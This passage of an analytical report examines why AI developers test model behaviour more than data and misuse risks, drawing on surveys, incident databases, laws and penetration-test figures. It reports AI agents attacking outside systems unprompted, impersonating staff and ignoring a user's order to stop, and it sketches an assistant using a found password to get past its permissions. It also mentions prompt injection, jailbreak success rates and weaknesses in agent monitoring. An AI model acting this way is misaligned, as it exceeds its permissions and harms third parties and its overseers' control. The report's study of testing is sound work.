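Because the survey's respondents were individual IT workers, this arrangement may also lead it to exaggerate the gap in companies with active compliance teams. Suppose the bank's privacy team searches the support conversations for account numbers before it lets an engineer use the conversations. The engineer could truthfully report giving data tests low priority, even though the bank tests the data thoroughly.

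Work can go undone when everyone assumes that another team has done it. *No One to Blame* (2026) catalogues the conditions that leave nobody accountable for an AI failure, including cases in which several teams or levels of management share responsibility. One developer told Tang and colleagues that there was no need to report a model's bias because its training dataset was public, and guessed that other people might be evaluating it.

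Developers can pass responsibility for misuse to users. One person told Gao and colleagues that disclaimers in documentation were a way to avoid responsibility for failures. The bank could write "Do not use this assistant for unlawful purposes" in its terms and treat misuse as dealt with, although the warning would be unlikely to deter a fraudster.

Developers can more easily leave misuse to users when nobody has written down what misuse to expect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. One developer in Tang and colleagues' study called predictions of misuse "a speculative guess". This developer tried to find problems by testing with colleagues but felt that this was not systematic enough. The developer also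 often asked the company's legal consultants, who suggested kinds of misuse the developer had not considered.

Divided responsibility therefore explains why developers give low priority to testing for misuse and testing a supplier's data. It is a weaker explanation for why they would neglect fine-tuning data, which a downstream developer usually controls. If engineers look after the parts they control, we would expect the bank's engineers to check the support conversations carefully. The survey asked about testing for data risks as a whole, so its results can't show whether developers test their own data more than a supplier's.

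Passing on responsibility doesn't always protect a company when something goes wrong. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, but companies in them can still face legal liability and damage to their reputation for problems that began elsewhere. The paper cites the $1 million fine that the US communications regulator imposed on Lingo Telecom for transmitting AI-generated phone calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. A bank that expected a similar fine would have a good reason to test its assistant for misuse, regardless of its terms of use. The incentive is weaker if investigators can rarely trace a scam message back to the assistant.

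### Findings about data can create legal exposure

If the bank searches its old conversations and finds 2,000 that mention customers' illnesses, it can no longer say it didn't know about them. It may have to delete them, tell a regulator or explain in court why it used them. A model developer that finds pirated books in its training data has a similar problem. Either company might therefore prefer to publish little about its data, or not to search it.

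There is direct evidence that legal worries discourage developers from publishing. A developer told Tang and colleagues that some of their training data was copyrighted and that distributing it could lead to legal trouble. Developers in this position would often publish basic facts, such as the size of a dataset, but withhold details that might reveal a violation.

Commercial secrecy can have the same result. One developer in the study feared that releasing a dataset would help competitors build a rival product. Another said that her company required a vice-president's approval before it published a dataset, and that industry was becoming more secretive about data and models. An outsider who sees an empty section on training data usually can't tell whether the company left it blank for legal or commercial reasons.

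All this evidence concerns disclosure, and a company could search its data thoroughly but keep the results private. The idea that companies avoid searching because they fear what they might find is only conjecture. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers may have a similar worry, that outside assessors will uncover improprieties that create legal or reputational risks. But the paper presents this as a likely concern, not as something developers reported, and the assessors it describes would mainly examine how companies use AI internally.

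Failing to check the training data is also poor legal protection in many cases. If the bank trains the assistant on customers' account numbers and the assistant reveals them, the bank will have trouble defending itself by saying that nobody checked. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend searching the data before training, when the numbers are still easy to remove. Legal risk could then lead companies to run more data tests privately and publish fewer.

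The argument also applies beyond data. A published bias result could help someone sue for discrimination, and a log of successful scam requests could help a fraud victim sue. Legal exposure explains the low coverage of privacy in release reports fairly well. It explains the survey results poorly, because respondents described their own priorities and did not have to publish a dataset or a test result.

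### Deadlines cut optional tests

If the bank plans to launch on Monday and has three days left for testing, it will probably check fees first, because obvious mistakes would embarrass it on the first day. It may postpone testing scam requests and searching the old conversations a second time. Deadlines can turn a small existing preference into a large difference in what gets done.

Shortages of money and staff add to the pressure. One developer told Gao and colleagues that their company was small and did not have a big budget. Another, at a medium-sized organisation, had no AI safety specialist to consult. In Tang and colleagues' study, one team got help from its organisation's ethics team, whose specialists tried to jailbreak the model and helped write the section on bias and risks. A developer in an academic group without such support said that people who build models often don't know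 where to start with safety evaluation. That group could only publish a general warning that its models were prone to inventing facts.

However, the second team's main gap was a behaviour test, and these interviews don't show which tests teams cut first when time runs short.

Deadlines also affect outside testers of frontier models. In July 2026, some said they had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Costs are rising too. EquiStamp, which evaluates AI models, was asked for a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. One frontier company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

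These testers mostly work on dangerous capabilities, so their experience shows that time pressure can make misuse tests less thorough, but not that companies drop them in favour of behaviour tests.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that the underlying cause of the time shortage is that companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". A tester who demands another three weeks may not be invited back.

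Employee-like access can help with some of this, but early projects were also short. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown ones. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's computer systems during a test. The two organisations could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

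### Which tests does the law require?

Comparing legal requirements across risks gives a rough check on whether companies mostly run the tests they have to. If they do, we would expect strict requirements for the risks they test most and loose ones for the others.

| Rule | Behaviour | Data | Misuse | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Records of test results | Public summary of training content; records of the data's origin | Record of the acceptable-use policy | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
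| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Tests for large-scale risks such as loss of control | Security for the model | Tests for large-scale risks such as weapons and cyber attacks | Same dates |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | No general test of answers | Regular tests of security measures; impact assessments for high-risk uses | No general test | In application since May 2018 |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | Assessment of loss-of-control risk | Security for unreleased models | Assessment of catastrophic risks such as weapons | In effect since January 2026 |
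| Company safety frameworks | Loss of control or similar risks | Security for the model | Tests for biological, chemical and cyber threats | Voluntary, though some laws now require a published framework |

The rules aimed at AI mostly require companies to test for severe misuse and to record or secure data. A model developer can write the EU's public summary of training content without searching the data for account numbers. Article 32 of the GDPR comes closer to requiring data tests, because it lists regular testing among suitable security measures. For the bank, that could mean having an employee who lacks permission try to open the support conversations. This test would produce evidence about a data risk without involving the AI model, so a developer might not think of it when answering a survey about testing AI.

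None of these rules sets a general requirement for correct answers about overdraft fees. The bank also wouldn't normally take on the EU's duties for general-purpose models just by fine-tuning one on its own conversations, because those duties fall mainly on the company that trained the model. Yet downstream developers give behaviour tests the highest priority. Specific testing requirements therefore can't explain why behaviour comes first in the survey, and pressure from customers is a better explanation.

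Other laws can still make a company liable for wrong answers without requiring it to test for them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's incorrect advice about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision would give a bank a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to check what its assistant tells customers about fees.

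Company rules can also change how people handle data, though they often lead to safeguards rather than tests. Company policy required one of Gao and colleagues' interviewees to encrypt datasets before transferring them. Another interviewee's small team had only a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office. Vague rules have less predictable effects. A third developer had to avoid any "untrusted third-party library" (ready-made code from outside the company), but the policy did not define "untrusted", so the team sometimes had to decide for itself.

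### Do rules explain misuse testing at frontier companies?

Some frontier companies were already testing heavily for severe misuse before the new laws took effect, so those laws can't have started the testing. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI had reported dangerous-capability tests for o1, and Anthropic for Claude 3.5, before the EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. The companies may have expected regulation and tried to shape or prepare for it, but no law of this kind yet required the tests.

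The voluntary frameworks fit the pattern better. They concentrate on catastrophic harm, which would explain why frontier companies publish tests on biological weapons but much less on everyday fraud. The frameworks also help staff defend biological-weapons tests when a deadline approaches, because skipping one would break a public promise. Companies have made no similar promise to run privacy benchmarks.

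However, each company wrote its own framework. A company whose leaders worry about biological weapons will probably promise to test for them, and would probably have run some tests anyway. The framework may therefore reflect the leaders' concern as much as it causes the testing. Comparing companies with and without frameworks would not separate the effect of the framework from that of the concern, because companies that care more about misuse are more likely to write one.

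The frameworks are also flexible about outside tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for it "when available and feasible". This wording lets a company shorten or skip an outside test without clearly breaking its promise. The testers who complained to Axios about having only a few days could therefore cite little in the frameworks to support their complaint.

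Newer rules are firmer. Companies can choose to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. Illinois' SB 315, from 2026, requires large frontier developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. If these rules work as intended, companies should find it harder to cut outside testing for severe misuse. But the rules give them little reason to publish more tests for privacy or ordinary fraud.

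Some of the latest commitments may increase attention to behaviour instead. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these evaluators start by examining how companies monitor their AI agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether models behave as their developers intend. They do not include training data or misuse by customers among these starting points. The choice is understandable, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone asking them to. It also resembles the bank's reaction to a complaint about fees, because in both cases the next tests focus on a failure that people noticed.

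## Are data and misuse risks handled by means other than tests?

Data and misuse risks are partly handled by means other than tests. Developers clean data, filter requests and restrict access, and their colleagues run privacy reviews and security tests that a survey of developers would mostly miss. Less testing therefore doesn't necessarily mean less effort. But most safeguards work only some of the time, and a company needs a test to find out how often.

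### Cleaning and securing data

Respondents to the survey by Gao and colleagues gave the highest average priority to ensuring dataset quality (3.25 out of 4) and following security practices (3.24). More than 80% called each a regular or priority task for all three kinds of risk. Testing averaged about 3.04 across the three risks.

According to the interviews, the team that fine-tuned its speech-recognition model for rural accents worked with local organisations to collect the recordings. Others removed violent, biased or personal material from their fine-tuning data, by hand or with automated filters. Security practices included keeping databases and training on the company's own premises, encrypting data and models, making backups, and publishing only some of the saved versions of a model.

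Some of this work does little about data risks. Recording more accents mainly improves the model's behaviour. Encryption protects the bank's support conversations if someone steals a laptop, but the bank has to decrypt them before training on them, so the model can still learn the account numbers.

The high scores also don't explain why developers test behaviour more. They would do so only if developers relied on safeguards more for data and misuse than for behaviour, and Gao and colleagues mention no significant difference between the risks for either practice. Their survey responses are public, so researchers could check more directly whether the people who gave data tests low priority gave data cleaning unusually high priority.

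The survey may also have missed some data tests. Three of the 16 interviewees described examining what a dataset contained, one of them by reading random entries. Gao and colleagues classed this as understanding the dataset rather than testing, and left it out of the survey because fewer than half of the interviewees had mentioned it. Respondents who did the same may have reported it under dataset quality, so the 3.25 may include some testing.

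### Filters, monitoring and restricted access

The survey provides even less information about misuse, because it also left out filters and monitoring. Seven of the 16 interviewees mentioned filters, and seven mentioned monitoring. One interviewee ran a model's output through Llama Guard, a free model from Meta that classifies unsafe text, and received a notification for every prompt users sent. Another used search patterns to delete personal details from replies.

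Companies that train models can add safeguards at several stages. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, which summarises the International AI Safety Report, describes training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, and tracking use after release. The 2025 Anthropic report on recruitment fraud and malware came from this kind of tracking. Several companies' safety frameworks also include access controls for advanced models. A company could, for example, close the account of a customer who writes scam messages, or offer its strongest cyber features only to security firms it has verified.

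Model developers can also reduce misuse by removing harmful material from the training data. This can make a model less useful for complex tasks such as building weapons. It works less well for offensive text, because the datasets are too large to clean.

Many of these safeguards stop working once anyone can download the model. A fraudster who runs a model on his own computer has no account for the developer to close, and he can fine-tune the model to weaken its refusals. If the bank builds its assistant on a downloaded model, the bank has to do the monitoring itself.

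Attackers also get past safeguards on models that companies keep under their control. According to Help Net Security, attackers succeed about half the time when they get ten attempts.

How much a second filter helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a bank uses two filters that each stop 90% of fraud requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of requests get past both, but if the same disguises fool both, 10% get through, as many as with one filter. The bank can find out which is true only by testing both filters together on disguised requests.

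### Privacy reviews

Developers who give data tests low priority may work alongside people whose job is to review data. Of the 16 developers Gao and colleagues interviewed, nine described working with other teams or outside experts on AI failures, and survey respondents gave this practice an average priority of 3.09. One interviewee had to document details such as which model the team used and how robust it was, so that the company could audit them.

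A privacy review can begin before there is anything to test. The tool *Privy* helps teams identify an AI product's privacy risks and produces a one-page report. In *Privy* (2025), 11 practitioners used an early version on consumer products they had worked on at an early stage. At the bank, a review like this could lead the team to leave the support conversations out of training, which would prevent more harm than any later search for account numbers.

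However, reviews often cover only what the rules require. Lee, Gao and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 companies who had done privacy work on consumer AI products (*I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, 2024). Regulations and company policies guided most of this work, and practitioners had little motivation to go beyond the minimum. Few knew about the AI-specific privacy problems that researchers had already documented.

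The practitioners did use automated audits, some of which would count as data tests. But their tools were generally not designed for AI and did little about the risks that AI adds. The bank's privacy team might confirm that customers had agreed to the use of their conversations and that staff would delete the files on time, but never test whether someone could extract an account number from the finished assistant.

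Lee and colleagues recruited people who already had experience of privacy work, so the study probably makes that work look better than it usually is. The study also gives only limited support to the idea that surveys of developers miss this work because separate teams do it. Many of the participants were researchers, software engineers and designers, so a survey of developers could have reached some of them.

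### Penetration tests

Some misuse testing is probably also hidden in the work of security teams. They often commission penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission. For example, if a specialist hides an instruction in a document and a bank's assistant obeys it, the bank has learned something about misuse without its developers running a test.

The most detailed figures come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests and so benefits when customers worry about AI security. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* reported findings from five years of Cobalt's tests and a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners. The Cyentia Institute, an outside research firm, analysed the test data, according to Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*.

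| Cobalt's figures for 2026 | AI systems | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Findings rated high risk | 32% | 12% across all its tests |
| High-risk findings that customers fixed | 38% | 77% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data |
| Median time to fix a high-risk finding | 36 days | 19 days for AI systems in 2025 |

Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports that prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions override the developer's, made up 37.6% of the AI findings, and disclosure of sensitive information 6.2%. Some companies are therefore paying for tests of deliberate attacks, and those tests might not appear in their developers' survey answers or in open-source code.

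The test data don't measure how common such tests are, because they cover only customers who had paid Cobalt for one. Testing alone also doesn't remove the risks it finds. Customers had left about 62% of the high-risk AI findings unfixed, down from 79% the previous year. One reason is that a flaw may lie in a model that only its supplier can change. The longer repair time isn't necessarily a bad sign, since Cobalt thinks that teams fixed the easy problems first and have now started on the harder ones.

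Other answers suggest that companies can be too confident that someone else has done the work. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*, reports that 86% of organisations in Cobalt's research use suppliers' tools without proof of security testing. In the same research, 57% of senior executives believed their organisation consistently fixed security problems on time, but only 15% of the security staff who did the work agreed.

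### How much does a masking tool miss?

Masking probably looks more like a replacement for a data test than any other safeguard does, but in practice it always leaves some personal details in the bank's conversations. A tool that catches 98% of one million details leaves 20,000 behind. A data test would have nothing to find only if the software removed every name and account number.

The 98% figure comes from OpenAI's tests of Privacy Filter, a free model it released in April 2026 that finds and masks personal details in text and is small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own work. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the tool found 98.0% of the personal information in a large artificial dataset, but only 79.5% in a set of legal and medical questions. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, independently tested the tool on other kinds of text, including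 two that resemble the bank's.

| Text | Tester | Share found | Missed per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial text in six languages | OpenAI | 98.0% | 20,000 |
| Legal and medical questions | OpenAI | 79.5% | 205,000 |
| Customer support in English | Uppala | 84.1% | 159,000 |
| Financial documents in English | Uppala | 49.0% | 510,000 |

OpenAI scored the tool on pieces of words, while Uppala counted a detail as found only if the tool marked exactly where it started and ended. Some details that Uppala counted as missed were therefore partly masked. OpenAI reported 98% on one dataset, and Uppala's stricter rule gave 85% on data from the same publisher. The scoring rule may explain much of that difference, but not the further drop to 49% on financial documents, because Uppala scored those documents and the publisher's data in the same way.

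Uppala attributes the low figure to details such as employers' names and descriptions of benefits, which have no standard format. The tool also did badly on account numbers in the financial documents. It scored 0.39 on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 on customer-support text.

How well the tool works also depends on how the bank prepares the text. In OpenAI's experiments, the tool found 92% of phone numbers when a clue such as "my home number" came first, but only 32% when the number stood alone. If an employee asks for a phone number and the customer replies with only digits, the clue is in the employee's message, so a bank that masks each message separately would run the tool on the digits without that clue.

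Masking too much is also a problem. In Uppala's test on English support text, more than half of the passages the tool marked didn't exactly match a personal detail. If the tool masks dates or product names that the assistant needs to learn, a data safeguard could cause wrong answers, and the bank would need another behaviour test to detect them.

### From missed details to exposed customers

A tool that misses few personal details can still leave at least one in many conversations. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) counts a document as leaking if any original detail remains. The UK documents in its test set average about 26 details each. If a tool removes 98% of details and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one detail survives in a document with 26 is 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41%.

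Suppose each of 200,000 conversations contains five of the bank's million details. The chance that a conversation contains at least one missed detail is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, which is about 19,200 conversations. If the misses cluster, for example because the tool fails on one unusual name that appears five times in a conversation, the missed details will be concentrated in fewer conversations.

A simple test would quickly expose the problem. If staff read 300 randomly chosen masked conversations, they should expect to find a surviving detail in about 29. A bank that relied on the published 98% figure and skipped the test would train its assistant on all 19,200.

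The bank could measure the tool's accuracy on its own text by having staff mark every personal detail in about 200 unmasked conversations, roughly 1,000 details in all, and then running the tool on them. If the tool missed 20, the Wilson interval for its miss rate would be about 1.3% to 3.1%, or 13,000 to 31,000 misses in the full collection. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger because details in the same conversation tend to be alike.

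The bank could fine-tune the tool on more marked conversations. When OpenAI fine-tuned Privacy Filter on a tenth of the training examples from the legal and medical set, the share the tool found rose from 79.5% to 96.0%. The bank would then need to test the improved tool on conversations it had not used for fine-tuning. OpenAI recommends testing the tool on the user's own kind of text and keeping human review for sensitive work, including finance.

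### When can a safeguard replace a test?

A safeguard can replace a test when it removes the source of the risk. If a bank never collects customers' medical details, it doesn't need to check whether its assistant reveals them. The bank would still be wise to read a few conversations, because customers volunteer information. If a safeguard only makes harm less likely, someone still needs to measure how often it fails.

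| Safeguard at the bank | What it prevents | What still needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| Keep support conversations out of training | The model learning from them | Almost nothing, beyond checking that no copy got in |
| Give the assistant no way to change a delivery address | The assistant sending a card to a fraudster's new address | Whether another tool allows the same change |
| Mask personal details | Most leaks from the training data | How many details remain |
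| Encrypt the files | A thief reading a stolen copy | Who can get the key, and what the model has learned |
| Filter fraud requests | The more obvious requests | How many disguised requests get through, and how many honest customers the filter blocks |
| Monitor use and close accounts | Repeated fraud by people the bank catches | What share of fraudsters it catches |

The first two safeguards make the product less capable. An assistant that can't change an address is safer but less useful to someone who has just moved house. Companies that want to keep that capability will usually choose a filter instead, which they then have to test.

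Monitoring is harder to separate from testing because it produces evidence as well as limiting harm. If the bank's staff find 40 fraud attempts in last month's conversations, they learn about real tricks that a test before launch might have missed. But they don't know whether they caught 40 out of 50 attempts or 40 out of 4,000, and some of the scams may already have worked. To estimate the share it catches, the bank could have staff pose as fraudsters in 100 live conversations, without warning the monitoring team, and count how many the team detects.

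## Are the risks that cause the most harm the ones tested least?

Incident records partly support the idea that developers neglect misuse. Malicious use accounts for about a quarter of recorded AI incidents but only 4% of the risks that developers mention in a large collection of model documentation. The records also support heavy behaviour testing, because unreliable output is the most common failure in them. They contain little about data harms, which outsiders rarely see. Even a complete record of past harm would not show where more testing would help most, since that depends on what the tests would find and whether anyone would fix it.

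### What went wrong in 874 incidents

Gao and colleagues downloaded their 874 incidents in January 2025 from the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports. Two of the researchers labelled each incident with one or more of the eight concerns from their interviews.

After two rounds of 50 incidents, the two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. For example, if chance would produce 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.71 means the coders agreed about 88% of the time. They labelled the remaining incidents in batches of 100 and resolved disagreements as they went. The labels are good enough for broad comparisons, but a gap of two or three percentage points means little.

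| Risk | Concern | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Unreliable output | 440 | 50.3% |
| Behaviour | Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32.4% |
| Behaviour | Leakage of private data from the model | 18 | 2.1% |
| Misuse | Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 30.9% |
| Misuse | Malicious use | 242 | 27.7% |
| Data | Content of the fine-tuning data | 66 | 7.6% |
| Data | Storage, access and transfer | 27 | 3.1% |
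| Data | Content of the pre-training data | 4 | 0.5% |

The incidents have 1,350 labels in total, or about 1.5 each, so adding the shares for each risk would count some incidents more than once. Between 50.3% and 84.8% of the incidents involved a behaviour risk, between 30.9% and 58.6% involved a misuse risk, and between 7.6% and 11.1% involved a data risk. Behaviour risks were probably the most common, but we can't be certain from these totals because the ranges for behaviour and misuse overlap.

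### Two readings of the same counts

Half of the incidents involved an unreliable system, and a manager at the bank could use that figure to defend testing behaviour first. But many of those systems were nothing like a bank's assistant. Gao and colleagues' main example is self-driving software that runs red lights or misidentifies objects. About 20% of the incidents involved safety-critical systems, compared with 9% of the projects that survey respondents described.

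A colleague could use the same figures to argue that the bank neglects misuse, and Gao et al. conclude the same about developers in general. Irresponsible or unintended use had the lowest importance rating in their survey, but it was the third most common concern in the incidents. In one of their examples, an automated system dismissed employees without human oversight. Testing by the developer might not have prevented this, because the employer chose to let the software decide.

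Both arguments are incomplete because the database contains only the failures that testing did not prevent. Suppose developers' tests catch 900 of 1,000 potential behaviour failures, while nobody tests for any of 100 potential misuse failures. The database would list 100 of each, and a reader could not tell from the equal counts which risk developers had tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that the many behaviour failures are a reason to doubt how well developers' tests work. That may be true, but the people they interviewed did not necessarily build any of the systems that failed.

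The low figures for data are the least informative. Coders can attribute an incident to pre-training data only if a news report explains what was in the data, and companies rarely disclose that. If a car fails to stop for a wheelchair user because its training images contained too few wheelchairs, the report will probably describe only the failure to stop, and coders would then count the incident as unreliable output. Gao and colleagues also note that data failures are reported less often because the database reflects what users see.

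A bystander can film a robotaxi on a railway line, but the public may learn of a data incident only if the organisation responsible announces it. In November 2026, the AI Incident Database listed a case at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, where a radiology research project had reportedly used patients' information in AI tools without authorisation. The source was the institution's notice to patients, who would probably not have found out otherwise. The institution told them there was no sign that anyone had misused the information.

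### The risks that developers write about

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares recorded incidents with the risks that developers mention in model cards, the documents that accompany models on Hugging Face. Of the 461,181 model cards on the site in July 2024, 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations, and about 85% of those sections had no substance. Most of the empty sections still contained the template's request for details. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described any risk.

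The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from these cards and sort them into seven categories. In samples of 50, it agreed with human coders 90% of the time on what to extract and 84% of the time on the category. They then sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database in the same way.

| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
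|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |

The share for malicious use is more than five times as high among the incidents as in the model cards, and the share for privacy and security is nearly three times as high. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents. Researchers pay these risks more attention than developers do. In the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, malicious use accounts for 17% of entries, and privacy and security for 12%.

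Model cards are weak evidence about testing, however. Like release reports, they can leave out tests that a developer ran, and a developer can warn of bias without checking for it. Many developers also copy their risk sections, and about 96% of the sections were exact duplicates. Rao and colleagues included the copies in their comparison, so the wording of a few popular models could dominate it. The copies may not have distorted the results much, since the paper reports the same 44% and 37% for the top two categories in its catalogue of unique risks.

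The comparison also mixes different kinds of AI. About 62% of the models on Hugging Face are language models, while many fraud incidents involve faked video or cloned voices. A developer whose model summarises text has no reason to warn about deepfakes.

Rao and colleagues and Gao and colleagues studied almost the same incidents, but depending on the method, misuse is involved in about a quarter of them or in as many as 59%. The two studies roughly agree on malicious use, at 22% and 27.7%. They differ on how often people relied on AI too much or used it for the wrong purpose. Gao and colleagues found irresponsible or unintended use in 30.9% of incidents, while the closest category in Rao and colleagues' study contains 2%. Rao and colleagues' shares add up to 100%, so they apparently put each incident in only one category. An employer's reliance on a faulty system could then be counted under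 "system failures" instead of misuse.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. The database's editors review each submission by hand, and its coverage leans towards English-language media and high-profile cases.

The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to search news in many languages for AI incidents. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the rise may come from people using AI more and journalists writing about it more.

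Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 into ten themes. The last column of the table, which is not part of Atherton's count, roughly matches these themes to the survey's categories.

| Theme | Incidents | Closest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | Misuse |
| Political influence operations | 25 | Mostly misuse |
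| Sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 | Misuse |
| Other faked media and identity harms | 12 | Mostly misuse |
| Vehicles, robots and physical safety | 18 | Behaviour |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 | Behaviour or misuse |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 | Behaviour or misuse |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Behaviour or misuse |
| Policing and other institutional decisions | 8 | Behaviour or misuse |
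| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | No clear match |

The four themes that are wholly or mostly misuse contain 76 incidents, or 51% of the batch. That is about twice the share of malicious use in the two studies of older incidents, but it doesn't show that misuse has doubled. Atherton warns that the themes do not measure how often harms occur, because the batch includes old events and reflects what the database's staff chose to research. For example, 14 of the 25 influence operations concern Kosovo because reports of faked media around an election there led Atherton to search local news for earlier cases.

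The database also gives each incident one entry, whatever its size. One entry in this batch is about scammers who used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to demand a vet's fee from a couple in Florida. A later one is about a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people of at least US$28 million. A single data incident can affect even more people. In August 2026, the OECD monitor listed ClarityCheck, a face-search service that had left more than 9 million facial images in an unsecured database. Data risks could therefore account for a small share of incidents but a large share of the people affected.

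Counts of past incidents are an even poorer guide to harms that have not happened yet. If nobody has used a model to carry out a biological attack, the database will not contain one, but frontier developers may still be right to test for that risk.

### AI attacks without a malicious user

Several AI agents, including those in the OpenAI and Claude incidents described earlier, broke into or attacked outside computer systems in 2026 although no malicious user had told them to. In late October, Trajectory Labs, a company that builds safety evaluations, was testing publicly available frontier models. According to the AI Incident Database, the agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. The incident involved three events, and Epoch AI had neither approved the first nor been warned of it.

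These incidents are hard to place in the survey's categories. They look like behaviour failures because the models did something harmful that nobody wanted. But developers usually study this kind of harm under misuse, and the testers arguably used the agents irresponsibly if they gave them an open route to the internet. Gao and colleagues' coders could have applied both labels.

How these are classified affects the judgement of whether developers test the right things. Classifying them as behaviour failures gives developers a reason to test behaviour even more, while classifying them as misuse adds to the evidence that developers neglect misuse. The table of 148 incidents has the same problem on a larger scale, because 49 of them could go under either heading. For instance, lawyers who filed invented citations received bad output and also relied on it too much. Counting all 49 as behaviour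 gives totals of 67 for behaviour and 76 for misuse, but counting them all as misuse changes the totals to 18 and 125.

Even the 11 incidents about agents and cybersecurity don't all require the same kind of test. In one, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails even though she had told it to stop. Testing for that means checking whether an agent obeys its owner. In another, someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot hand over $200,000 in digital tokens, which requires a test of whether the bot obeys strangers.

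Existing tests under either heading can miss an unprompted attack. Suppose an honest customer urgently needs a new card, but the bank's assistant lacks permission to order one. The assistant finds an employee's password in a policy document and uses it. Questions about fees or requests from a simulated fraudster would not reveal this problem. A test of the model's hacking skills would show that it could misuse a password, but not whether it would do so for an ordinary customer. The bank would need to give the assistant an innocent task, block the permitted route, leave a forbidden one open and see what it does.

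### What is one more hour of testing worth?

To show that a developer tests the wrong risks, a critic would have to show that moving some effort from one risk to another would prevent more harm. The value of one more hour of testing is roughly:

chance of finding a fault × harm avoided if someone fixes it × chance that someone fixes it

Suppose an engineer at the bank has a free hour. She could ask the assistant more questions about fees, or she could look for forgotten copies of the support conversations that outsiders can open. The numbers below are invented, and harm could be measured in thousands of pounds.

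| Use of the hour | Chance of finding a fault | Harm avoided if fixed | Chance of a fix | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: questions about fees | 0.5 | 10 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Data: search for exposed copies | 0.02 | 500 | 0.5 | 5 |

The data search is worth slightly more than the fee questions, although 49 out of 50 hours of searching would find nothing. If the chance of finding an exposed copy is 0.01 instead of 0.02, the value of the search falls to 2.5 and the fee questions are clearly better. Halving the harm or the chance of a fix has the same effect, because the formula multiplies all three.

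Each of these changes is plausible. For example, Cobalt's customers fixed only 38% of the high-risk problems its testers found in AI systems. If the bank fixed the same share of exposed files, the data search would be worth 0.02 × 500 × 0.38 = 3.8, less than the fee questions. The bank could then gain more by fixing known problems than by looking for new ones.

### How well can a company estimate these numbers?

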